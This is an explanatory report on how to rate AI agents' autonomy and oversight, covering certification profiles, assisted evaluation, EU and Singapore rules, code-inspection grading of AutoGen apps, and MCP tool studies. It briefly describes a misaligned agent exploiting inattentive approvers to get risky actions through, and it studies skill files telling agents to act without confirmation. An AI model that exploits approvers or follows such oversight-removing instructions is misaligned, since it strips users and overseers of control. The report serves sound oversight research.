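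*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the non-profit MLCommons, makes a more detailed proposal along these lines. Each agent gets a profile that describes its autonomy tier, its operational design domain, the kinds of action it may and may not take, and the controls around it. The profile expires after a set period. A new domain, a more consequential kind of action or the removal of a critical control can void it sooner.

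Unlike the proposed certificates, these profiles do not always need a third party. A bank can compile one from its own documents, test the agent itself or hire an independent assessor, and the profile records which it did. The overall assurance level is that of whichever of the four parts has the weakest evidence, so a profile cannot get a high level for a well-tested autonomy tier if the limits on what the agent can do are untested.

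The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one internal platform, so testing each agent separately could be impractical. For such cases, the draft by Hsu and colleagues proposes a profile for the whole platform, with a maximum autonomy tier that the software enforces for every agent on it. A breach of that maximum would void the profiles of all the agents that depend on it.

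### Assisted evaluation

An issuer would need a way to check a developer's claimed level. Ordinary benchmarks leave the user out, so Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person, or another AI agent playing that part, stands by to help. The test looks for the least help with which the agent reaches a chosen pass rate, T:

1. Run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches T, rate it level 5.
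2. If it falls short, repeat the tasks with a user who can approve or reject its actions. If it now reaches T, rate it level 4.
3. If it still falls short, let the user give advice and preferences as well, which corresponds to level 3.
4. Continue with the collaborator's role and then the operator's until the agent reaches T.

The user logs their involvement, and the tester uses the log to confirm the level. Starting with no help is inefficient for an agent that needs a lot of it, since a level 1 rating then takes five rounds. A tester can instead start at the level they expect and add or remove help from there.

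Suppose a tester sets T at 90% and asks an agent to book 50 trips per round. The agent can ask its user questions but does not have to. The tester runs the agent with two different models and changes nothing else. The figures are invented.

| Round | What the user can do | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 29 of 50 (58%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| 2 | Approve or reject actions | 38 of 50 (76%) | Not needed |
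| 3 | Also give advice and preferences | 46 of 50 (92%) | Not needed |
| **Level** | | **3** | **5** |

The result depends on the threshold. If T were 75%, the agent with the older model would be at level 4.

A more serious problem is that the rating in this example rose by two levels when only the model changed. Feng and colleagues want to measure autonomy separately from capability, but a better model needs less help and so gets a higher rating. This makes their rating close to the definition in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, which explicitly measures ability.

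The test finds the least help an agent needs, while a certificate is supposed to limit how much the agent does alone. In the first round, the older model failed to book 21 trips correctly, and some of those failures could have been wrong tickets that it bought without asking. The model gets level 3, which sounds cautious, because it fails without advice, but nothing forces it to ask for advice.

An enforced approval requirement would partly fix this. If the orchestration code blocks the payment tool until the user approves, the agent cannot complete a booking in the first round and cannot be rated above level 4, however good its model is. An assessor could find this block by reading the code. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a low-cost first check but note that it doesn't capture how the agent and user interact.

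Other measures don't reduce the result to one level. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions. At *k* = 0 the agent works alone, and raising *k* shows how much each extra intervention helps. Every intervention, though, is a person approving an action that the agent's security policy doesn't already allow.

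*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) instead has a model read the record of a task and score how independently the agent worked. The score drops if the user has to correct the agent's course, but not if the agent asks for essential information, such as the user's travel dates. An assisted evaluation would be more informative if corrections and requests for essential information were logged separately.

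### Agents that start unasked

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be a person or another AI agent. The five roles describe the user's involvement after that request.

If the user is an AI agent, approval may not involve a person. Suppose a general assistant asks the travel agent to book a flight and then approves the payment itself. The travel agent is still at level 4 because its user approved the purchase. An assessor would have to rate the whole chain of agents to find out whether a person had any say.

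Even when the user of an AI system is a person, such as a worker, someone else may have chosen its autonomy level or be responsible for the consequences (*From Tool to Agent*, 2026).

An agent that starts without a request is even harder to assign to a level. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) describes a simulated case in which an agent prepares a new flight booking overnight, gets the user's approval in the morning and then books it. The user acts as an approver but never made the initial request. If setting up the agent counts as a standing request, then every installed agent has one, and the definition no longer helps to show who started a particular task.

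A higher-level agent can also have less control than a lower-level one over when it becomes active, even though it has more control over how it works. Feng and colleagues allow a level 1 agent to offer suggestions without being asked, provided it waits for approval before acting. A level 5 agent might do nothing until someone gives it a task, then complete the task alone.

Several researchers deal with this by rating initiation separately:

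- Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, distinguish agents that wait for a prompt, agents that run on a schedule or after a set event, and agents that judge for themselves whether something is worth an interruption.
- Oh and colleagues separate what triggers the agent from how far it goes, which can mean preparing material, suggesting an action or carrying it out.
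- *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) keeps a single set of levels but describes who initiates a task separately from who executes it.

Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, suggests testing for the most independent kind of agent by removing every prompt, schedule and outside event and seeing whether the agent still does anything. This would distinguish an agent that finds its own work from one that runs on a timer. His results are weak evidence, however, because he rated all six systems himself and the only one to pass was his own.

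A second score for initiation would be enough to place the flight-rebooking agent. The agent would be at level 4 for the user's role, and the second score would show that it started the task.

### When approval becomes a formality

An agent rated level 4 asks for approval, but the user may approve everything without reading it. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also worry that a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with its user's, could exploit an inattentive user to get risky actions approved.

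Under their definition, the agent stays at level 4 because its design has not changed. This is practical because an assessor can rate the agent before anyone uses it, and the level does not vary between users. But two agents could have the same rating even if one agent's user checks every payment and the other's checks none.

Hsu and colleagues instead rate agents by what happens in practice. In their second-highest supervised tier, T2, a person approves every material action. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. If the approval records show that people accept everything automatically, the agent belongs in T3, regardless of its settings.

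The records would include how long people take to approve actions and how often they edit or reject them. These figures can be misread, because a person may need only two seconds to check a familiar train ticket, and a low rejection rate may mean that the agent makes few mistakes.

Planted errors give better evidence because the tester knows the right answer. For the travel agent, a tester could occasionally show the user a return flight on the wrong day and record whether the user rejects it. The orchestration code would block the payment either way. Hsu and colleagues propose such tests to check whether reviewers have stopped paying attention.

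Before an agent's release, a certificate issuer can rate it only on its design and perhaps on a trial with test users. Once real approval records exist, the issuer would find it hard to justify renewing the certificate without looking at them.

### The travel agent's role-based level

The table applies Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels and Safin and Balta's agency levels to the invented travel agent.

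| Version | User's role | Autonomy level | Agency level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Approver | 4 | 5: can make payments |
| A: copied sites | Approver | 4 | 2: no access to external systems |
| B: no approval | Observer | 5 | 5: can make payments |
| C: search only | Approver | 4 | 3: can only read |

The original agent is at level 4 because it plans the trip, chooses the flight and hotel, and asks the user only to approve the payment. If it also asked which neighbourhood or airline they preferred, it would be closer to level 3.

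Variant A has the same level as the original because its user has the same role. Interface's scale put it one level lower because a closed environment reduces the rating on that scale. In this five-level scheme, the difference appears only in the agency column.

Variant B reaches level 5 if the payment was the only point where the user could step in. If the agent can still stop to ask for a missing passport number, it would stay at level 4 on a strict reading, the same level as the original, even though it can spend the user's money without asking.

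Variant C is the hardest to rate. It stays at level 4 if removing tools affects agency but not autonomy. But the original agent needed approval only for payments, and variant C cannot pay for anything. Its user has nothing to approve and only waits for the results, which looks more like level 5. If the task is to arrange the whole trip, though, the user makes the plan and does the booking, which looks more like level 1.

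## How the EU's AI Act and Singapore's guidance use the factors

The EU's AI Act and Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* name several of the factors that researchers use to rate agents, but neither assigns an agent a level or a set of scores. The Act is binding law and classifies AI systems mainly by their purpose. Singapore's framework is voluntary advice for organisations that deploy agents.

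### Autonomy in the Act's definition

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". This definition appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text.

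The AI Act has no autonomy scale, although its definition of an AI system mentions "levels" of autonomy. According to Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, this means that AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention (Council of the EU, 2024). Autonomy is therefore part of the test for whether something counts as an AI system under the Act. A spam filter and an agent that runs a company's purchasing can both pass this test, and the result does not show which is more autonomous.

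The recital excludes software that only follows rules written by people, even if it runs unattended. A script that books the same flight every Monday would therefore probably fall outside the Act.

The recital covers both independence and capability, so it leaves unclear whether autonomy means what a system is allowed to do alone or what it is able to do alone. This matters little for the definition, because no duty depends on how autonomous a system is. The recital also defines environments as the contexts in which AI systems operate. Websites and roads therefore both count, but the definition doesn't distinguish closed environments from open ones.

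Under the AI Act, the rules for a system depend mostly on its use. The European Commission describes four categories: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency requirements, and everything else. Some systems used in employment, education and law enforcement are high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants could be high-risk even if a recruiter approves every decision, while a shopping agent that spends money unsupervised might only have to disclose that it is an AI. Control matters once a system is classed as high-risk, because its developers must then provide for human oversight.

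### Generality, autonomy and tools in Annex XIII

The factors have a more specific role in the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which developers build into other systems. Providers have extra duties if their model presents "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Recital 111* ties this risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or to a significant impact on the EU market.

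A model can get this status in two ways. Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. In doing so, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII.

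The annex has seven criteria. Six concern the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used, the types of input and output, the model's reach among businesses, and the number of end users. The other, point (e), covers benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, and includes something close to all three factors:

| Factor | Wording in point (e) | What the annex leaves open |
|---|---|---|
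| Generality | "the number of tasks without additional training", and adaptability to new, distinct tasks | What counts as one task |
| Control | "its level of autonomy" | How to measure it, and whether it means ability or permission |
| Environment access | "the tools it has access to" | What the tools can change, and whether anyone can undo it |

These criteria apply to models, although control and environment access depend largely on the system around the model. The annex doesn't specify which system the Commission should assess. If the Commission looks only at the provider's own product, it could miss what customers build, but if it assumes access to every possible tool, almost any capable model would look dangerous. Recital 111 acknowledges part of this problem, noting that a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer once deployers use it.

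The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that factors such as autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, so a high level of autonomy can decide the outcome but does not trigger designation automatically. A separate Commission explanation lists capability evaluations, number of users, scalability and access to tools as examples of the criteria, but not autonomy.

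The provider of a designated model has to manage the model's systemic risks, including those from its autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. The provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation, but must give reasons. Annex XIII probably matters most for models trained with less computation than the threshold, since those above it are already presumed to qualify. A small model that worked unusually well as an agent would be the obvious candidate for designation.

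### The July 2026 amendments and the guidance on agents

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Holistic AI's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by an AI compliance company, the duties for high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not delay the duties for general-purpose models or change the definition of an AI system. Annex XIII has also stayed the same since its adoption, according to Holistic AI's *Annex XIII*.

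The Commission can change the annex without a new law. *Article 52.4*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, lets it update the criteria by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament or the Council can block such an act by objecting within three months, or six if either extends the deadline. The Commission could therefore fairly quickly add a definition of a model's autonomy or a rule about which tools to count.

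The amendments mention agents once. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, includes a new list of codes for notified bodies, the organisations that check certain high-risk systems. One code covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Another covers generative AI systems, including those based on general-purpose models. Most current agents seem to fit the second code, so it is unclear which agents the first is for. A code affects only which organisation may check a system, not whether the system is high-risk.

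A change to supervision may affect agents more. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now has sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, regardless of how autonomous they are. For example, the AI Office supervises an AI travel agent if an AI company builds it on its own model, but a national authority usually supervises the same agent if a travel company builds it on someone else's model.

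The Commission has published little guidance on agents specifically. In a short answer, it says that agents are not a separate legal category and that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities also apply to agents. But the Commission calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary", and its AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. The Commission's longer *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover disclosure duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026.

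### Singapore's risk factors and limits

Singapore designed its framework for agents from the start. MDDI, the country's digital ministry, announced it on 22 January 2026 in the press release *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework covers every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that an update on 20 May extended the advice to agents in physical spaces, such as warehouses and delivery networks.

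IMDA lists three factors in the risk of an agent's actions: the scope of the actions it can take, whether they are reversible, and its level of autonomy. Blockport adds access to data, access to external systems and the complexity of the task. Most of these factors relate to environment access. Generality is largely missing, since task complexity is closer to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call goal complexity. Under these factors, an agent that does one simple job but can permanently delete customer records would raise more concerns than a general assistant that only drafts text. That ranking seems right for a company deciding whether to deploy an agent.

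IMDA advises organisations to set limits on an agent at the planning stage. They can restrict the tools and external systems it can reach, which reduces the effect of a mistake. They can also give the agent its own identity and access rights, which makes its actions easier to trace. *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Withers, describes the underlying principle as least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that answers questions about deliveries may need to read the order database but has no reason to edit it.

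The framework recommends human approval at significant checkpoints or before sensitive actions. Withers adds that requests should be "contextual and digestible", so that people can understand what they are approving. IMDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. Computer Weekly describes the approval checkpoints as a guard against this bias. They can only partly prevent it, since approval can become a formality.

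### Deciding without weights

Both texts leave the weighing of the factors to someone's judgement. The European Commission decides whether a model meets a legal standard, whereas in Singapore the organisation using the agent decides how to control it.

Suppose two models fall below the EU's computation threshold. The first can handle hundreds of kinds of task but often makes mistakes when unsupervised. The second only writes software, but can work alone for a day with dozens of tools. Annex XIII gives no rule for ranking them. The Commission could designate one, both or neither. For each model it designated, it would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

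That standard limits the Commission's freedom more than the list itself does. A weak model would not become equivalent to the most advanced ones just because its developer let it run unsupervised. The lack of set weights for the criteria also makes the rule harder to game, since a provider can't escape designation by slightly lowering one score. But it also means a provider can't work out in advance how much autonomy would be too much, though it can estimate how much computation it will use before training starts. Under the annex's only numerical cut-off, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

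Weights matter less in Singapore's framework because an organisation can deal with many of the factors separately. For example, it can require approval for irreversible actions and remove some of an agent's access if the agent can reach too many systems, without deciding how much reversibility counts relative to access. It still has to weigh the factors against each other when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable or which of two agents to deploy.

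Under Singapore's guidance, the organisation also has a conflict of interest. It decides which checkpoints are "significant" and which actions are "sensitive", but it may lose time or customers whenever the agent stops to ask. Because the framework is voluntary, it can do little about a company that defines both terms narrowly. The European Commission has no such stake in a particular model, but Annex XIII of the AI Act doesn't let it decide when an individual agent must ask for approval.

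### The travel agent under both texts

Neither text rates agents, so the table gives one reading of how each would apply to the invented travel agent.

| Version | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Original | AI system, not high-risk, with a possible disclosure duty | Approval is already in place for the most sensitive action |
| A: copied sites | Probably outside the Act if it is a test before release | Low risk, with little need for approval |
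| B: no approval | Same as the original | Highest risk, and a strong case for approval of some payments |
| C: search only | Same as the original | Low risk, with no need for card or passport details |

Under the Act, removing the approval requirement doesn't change the agent's category, because travel booking is not a listed high-risk use. The model's status under Annex XIII is probably also the same for all four versions, since they use the same model.

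The environment does matter for variant A. The Act exempts testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". A developer who moved an unreleased agent from copied websites to live ones would therefore probably lose the exemption.

The disclosure duty depends on whom the agent deals with. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide for developers, explains that people must be told when they are talking to an AI unless it is obvious. It would be obvious to the user who set the agent to work, but not necessarily to a hotel receptionist it messages.

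Singapore's framework would distinguish the original from variant B, and it also suggests versions between them. A developer could let the agent buy refundable tickets without approval and require approval for the rest. A payment card capped at $1,500 would also enforce the user's spending instruction by limiting the agent's access.

Reversibility is harder to apply to hotel bookings. A booking with free cancellation is reversible for the user, so a developer might not require approval for it. But a late cancellation can leave the hotel with an empty room, and the developer would have to decide whether the hotel's loss makes the booking a sensitive action.

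## Reading autonomy from an agent's code

Annex XIII requires the European Commission to consider a model's autonomy, and Singapore's guidance advises organisations to consider an agent's autonomy, but neither explains how to measure it. In a February 2025 pilot, Cihon and colleagues tried reading an agent's orchestration code without running the agent. The code shows which tools the developer has connected, where the agent runs and when it must consult a person. An assessor can grade those choices without knowing how capable the model is.

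Inspecting an agent's code costs less than a test run, works before release and can't cause harm. For example, an assessor can check whether an agent is able to spend money without giving it any. The drawback is that the assessor doesn't see the agent in use, unlike a tester in Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation.

### The five attributes

Cihon and colleagues, drawing partly on ALFUS and the SAE levels, divide autonomy into impact and oversight. Impact covers the agent's actions and its environment. Oversight covers orchestration (how the agents in a system pass work to one another and when they stop), the human in the loop, and observability (how well people can see what the system is doing). The pilot covered agents built with AutoGen, an open-source framework that supplies ready-made orchestration code. More than 2,300 other GitHub projects depended on AutoGen at the time.

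Each attribute has three grades, and the highest always means the most autonomy. A system that keeps no logs therefore gets the highest grade for observability. The table shows the settings that decide each grade. A Docker container (second row) is an isolated space on a computer where a program can run.

| Attribute | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only: `code_execution_config` is False | Preset tools: also False, but the instructions tell the agent to "execute the function" | Any code: the setting is not False |
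| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power: `use_docker` is True, no `browser_config` | Docker container: `use_docker` is True, with a `browser_config` | Internet and the local machine: `use_docker` is False |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence: at most one round or automatic reply | Flexible but finite: a limit above one | Unbounded: no limit in the code |
| Human in the loop | Agent always consults the user: `human_input_mode` is ALWAYS | User decides when to stop: TERMINATE, or a mixture | Agent never consults the user: NEVER |
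| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for the user | Logs | No logs |

This scheme includes environment access in the autonomy rating. Moving an agent into a container lowers one of its grades but would not change its level under Feng and colleagues' system.

Missing settings are harder to interpret than the table suggests, because AutoGen fills them in with defaults. An application with no reply limit in its code gets the highest orchestration grade. But AG2's *UserProxyAgent*, a documentation page from a project that continues AutoGen's original code, gives a fallback limit of 100 consecutive automatic replies, which is high but still a limit.

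Code execution is harder to rate because the default depends on the type of agent. A "user proxy", which stands in for the user, can run code unless the developer turns this off, while AG2's general agent type can run code only if the developer turns it on. The pilot's rule gives the highest grade whenever the "off" setting is missing, which would be right for a user proxy but wrong for the general type.

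### What the ten applications scored

Cihon and colleagues chose the five most popular projects that depended on AutoGen, measured by GitHub stars, and five others they considered significant. Three researchers graded each application and then agreed on these results:

| Application | Actions | Environment | Orchestration | Human in the loop | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen Studio | Highest | Highest | Middle | Highest | Middle |
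| Composio | Highest | Highest | Lowest | Highest | Lowest |
| Sibyl System | Highest | Highest | Middle | Highest | Middle |
| Dream Team | Highest | Middle | Middle | Highest | Lowest |
| GraphRAG Ollama | Middle | Lowest | Lowest | Lowest | Middle |
| AutoTx | Middle | Middle | Middle | Highest | Middle |
| Letta | Highest | Highest | Highest | Highest | Lowest |
| h2oGPT | Highest | Highest | Middle | Middle | Lowest |
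| Langflow | Highest | Highest | Highest | Highest | Lowest |
| GPT-Academic | Highest | Highest | Highest | Lowest | Middle |

Eight applications got the highest grade for actions, seven for environment, seven for human in the loop and three for orchestration. None got it for observability. Half of them got it for all three of actions, environment and human in the loop, so they could run any code, outside a container, without consulting anyone. GPT-Academic had the same freedom of action but always consulted its user, and a single autonomy level would not show this difference.

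These are popular developer tools, so the proportions are weak evidence about agents in general. AutoGen Studio and Composio are also platforms for building agents. Their grades reflect what the platforms permit, and an agent built on either could have much less autonomy.

Two of the paper's remarks fit its table poorly. Cihon and colleagues write that developers mostly kept AutoGen's defaults, and that Composio was an exception because it repeatedly ran code outside Docker. Seven of the ten applications got the grade for running code outside Docker, though Docker had been the default since version 0.2.8, according to AG2's *Code execution is now by default inside docker container* (2024). Some of the applications may have used older versions.

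Dream Team and GraphRAG Ollama each have one agent that consults a person while the rest work alone. Under the published rule, this mixture should get the middle grade, but Dream Team got the highest and GraphRAG Ollama the lowest. The person may be only a fallback in one and the main source of input in the other. That would be a sensible reason for different grades, but raters would have to judge the whole program, not just the setting.

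### How far the raters agreed

Cihon and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over the applications. Three raters make three pairs, so an application scores 1 if all three give the same grade, 1/3 if only two do, and 0 if all differ. Pₑ is the share expected by chance, calculated by squaring the proportion of ratings in each grade and adding the squares. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

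The overall kappa was 0.64. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement, although the two statisticians who proposed those labels in 1977 based them on personal opinion. Kappas for single attributes ranged from 0.30 to 0.67.

The last two columns below are rough estimates based on the assumption that the three raters' individual grades had the same proportions as the final, agreed ones.

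| Attribute | Kappa | Estimated chance agreement | Estimated actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 0.67 | 38% | 80% |
| Human in the loop | 0.65 | 54% | 84% |
| Environment | 0.60 | 54% | 82% |
| Observability | 0.47 | 50% | 74% |
| Actions | 0.30 | 68% | 78% |

For actions, eight applications ended up with the highest grade and two with the middle one, so chance agreement is about 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A kappa of 0.30 then implies that the raters agreed about 78% of the time (0.68 + 0.30 × 0.32). They probably agreed about actions almost as often as about orchestration, where the grades were spread more evenly, but agreement is less informative when most applications belong in the same grade.

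The same effect explains why the overall kappa is well above 0.54, the average for the five attributes. Pooling the attributes spreads the grades out, which lowers chance agreement. These figures are also fragile because they come from only ten applications. If one rater changed one grade, the kappa for actions could move by more than 0.1.

Still, Cihon and colleagues identify real reasons for disagreement:

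- **Actions.** Developers can add their own tools or a second framework, so AutoGen's settings may not reveal everything an agent can do.
- **Environment.** An agent in a restricted environment may still reach further by calling other systems.
- **Observability.** Logs that help a developer find a bug may tell an ordinary user nothing, and the raters found it hard to draw the line.

They also doubt the human-in-the-loop grades, even though the raters mostly agreed on them. One agent might ask for approval after each mouse click, and another only after trying several ways to find information. Which is more autonomous depends on what the user is approving, and the three settings don't record that.

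### Two meanings of "closed"

A container protects the computer it runs on. If an agent in a container deletes files, the computer's own files normally survive. But according to Docker's *Networking overview*, containers can make outgoing connections by default, so the agent can reach the internet if the computer is online. An agent in a default container could therefore email a stranger even if it couldn't damage the developer's laptop.

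So "closed" can mean that the host is safe or that the outside world is safe. A developer who wants both must also restrict the network. Docker's "none" network setting cuts a container off from the host and from other containers, while its internal networks let containers reach one another but nothing outside. An internal network would suit variant A of the travel agent, which only needs to reach copies of travel sites.

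Under the pilot's descriptions, the middle environment grade is for containers, and the lowest is for environments with limits on internet access, memory or computing power. GraphRAG Ollama received the lowest grade, but the setting for that grade shows only that the developer used Docker and did not configure AutoGen's browser. Code running in the container could still download a web page without that browser, so the grade is weak evidence that GraphRAG Ollama could not get online.

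The Docker setting can also lead to a grade that is too high. If a developer runs the whole application in a container, the host stays protected even with AutoGen's own use of Docker turned off, but the rule still gives the highest grade. In AG2, developers can turn Docker off for every agent at once with an environment variable, which can be stored on the computer instead of in the program. An inspector who had only the program's files could easily miss it.

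### Why generality went unrated

Cihon and colleagues wanted a fuller taxonomy to include how specific an agent's goals are, but they did not grade this in the pilot. Goals depend on the model and on what happens in use. A user could give the same code a specific goal, such as "book the 9:40 to Boston", or a broad one, such as "sort out my travel for the year".

The actions grade is not a reliable measure of generality. The ability to run any code lets an agent attempt almost any task on a computer, but a developer could give that ability to an agent that only makes charts. A browser is useful for thousands of tasks, yet it earns only the middle grade because it is a preset tool. The pilot covers control and environment access but leaves out generality for this practical reason, so the omission doesn't imply that generality is irrelevant to autonomy. An assessor who wanted to use Interface's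 liability levels would have to find out the range of tasks in some other way, perhaps from the agent's instructions or from tests.

The pilot also doesn't cover what an agent does when something fails or how it deals with agents outside its own system. Its settings are also becoming outdated. Microsoft (2026) describes its Agent Framework as the successor to AutoGen. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, AutoGen now gets fixes but no new features. The five attributes could be applied to another framework, but someone would have to work out which of its settings correspond to each grade.

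### Sorting 177,000 tools

Cihon and colleagues hoped to extend their method to every open-source AutoGen application, using AI for some of the grading. Later studies have been larger but did not grade autonomy. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), for instance, examines how the developers of 157 open-source agent projects check quality.

Another of these studies is *How are AI agents used?* by Merlin Stein, who also worked on the pilot. It covers tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Developers publish these tools in small programs called MCP servers. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sort them by what they do and how open an environment they reach:

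| | Perception (reads data) | Reasoning (analyses data) | Action (changes something) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Work through biomedical questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| General-purpose | Search the internet | Check any website's accessibility | Operate a computer |

The label "general-purpose" describes the environment a tool can reach. A tool is general-purpose if it gives access to an unconstrained space such as the web, and narrow if it connects to one specified service. The label therefore merges generality with environment access, although the two can differ. Stein also asked the model whether each tool was useful across industries, and gave calendar tools as an example. A calendar tool is useful in almost any job, but it may reach only one calendar service.

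Action tools rose from 27% of monthly downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%. The two trends are connected, because 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that can act. Agents with the most open environments also tend to be able to change things in them, which gives some support to schemes like Interface's, in which the factors are expected to rise together. They often don't, though, since 86% of the tools published over the whole period were narrow, including many that can act.

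The percentages describe installations, and nobody knows how often agents then used the tools. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers one tool that reads email and nine that change it, installing it just to read email adds nine action tools to the count. The data also leaves out companies' private tools and probably overrepresents developers.

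People checked samples of the classifications without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on what a tool does (kappa 0.7), but only 72% of the time on whether its environment is open (kappa 0.3). In the pilot, kappa had been lower for actions than for environment. The order may have reversed because the questions changed. Deciding whether one tool reads or changes something is easier than listing everything a whole application can do, while whether an environment is "unconstrained" is a vaguer question than whether a program uses Docker.

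The two studies also use "autonomy" differently. The pilot includes actions and environment in it, while the later study ties autonomy to configuration and assigns actions and environment to the agent's "action space". But Stein also has a "payment autonomy" scale with five levels: no payment functions (0), viewing payment information (1), creating a payment request (2), paying through a company such as Stripe (3) and paying directly, such as by blockchain transfer (4). This scale mostly ranks what a tool can do with money, so an agent that must ask before every transfer could use a tool rated 4. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

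### Instructions that remove oversight

General-purpose tools reveal little about what an agent will do with them, so Stein suggests also tracking "skills". A skill is a file of written instructions that an agent loads for matching tasks. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) searched 1.53 million English-language skills for lines that change how much control people have over the agent.

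The phrase "push without confirmation" loosens oversight when it appears as a step in a workflow but tightens it under the heading "Never", so a search for key phrases isn't enough. Sanko and Tian used key phrases only to find lines that might affect oversight, labelled 2,097 of them by hand, and trained a classifier to label the rest.

About one skill in seventeen has a line that loosens oversight, for example by telling the agent to proceed without asking. About one in six has a line that tightens it. In the hand-labelled sample, 70% of the loosening lines applied unconditionally. In a test set, the classifier found only 61% of the loosening lines, and 70% of the lines it flagged were actually loosening, so the true share of skills that loosen oversight is probably somewhat higher. Among skills with a similar amount of text about oversight, those that install software or use administrator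 rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of loosening it.

Some checkpoints exist only in an agent's instructions. If the developer of the travel agent wrote "ask before paying" in its instructions, a skill that says "book without asking" might override that, but the skill cannot remove a block on the payment tool in the orchestration code. An inspector would need to read the instructions as well as the code, and check whether the agent can load new instructions later.

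Sanko and Tian also made their labels more consistent by clarifying the labelling rules. One of them and a language model labelled the same lines independently. Their kappa rose from 0.67 to 0.82 for the main label, and from 0.17 to 0.85 for whether a loosening line applied only under certain conditions. Agreement between a person and a model is weaker evidence than agreement between two people, but these gains suggest that more precise definitions might also raise the pilot's lower scores.

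### Grading the travel agent from imagined settings

Suppose a developer builds the travel agent with AutoGen. All of the following settings are imaginary:

- Code execution is off, and the agent has preset tools for browsing, booking and paying.
- The whole program runs in a Docker container with internet access.
- The agent can send at most 50 automatic replies in a row.
- `human_input_mode` is NEVER, but the payment tool's own code waits for the user's approval.
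- The program keeps logs but has no display for the user.

Variant A runs on an internal network with the copied sites. Variant B has no approval check in its payment tool. Variant C has only a flight-search tool.

| Version | Actions | Environment | Orchestration | Human in the loop | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Middle | Middle | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| A: copied sites | Middle | Lowest | Middle | Middle | Middle |
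| B: no approval | Middle | Middle | Middle | Highest | Middle |
| C: search only | Middle | Middle | Middle | Highest | Middle |

The environment grades follow the pilot's descriptions, because `use_docker` is part of the code execution setting and wouldn't appear in a program that turns code execution off. The original's middle grade for human in the loop also requires some judgement, because the approval check is in the payment tool's code. An inspector who looked only at `human_input_mode` would see NEVER and give the original the highest grade, the same as variant B.

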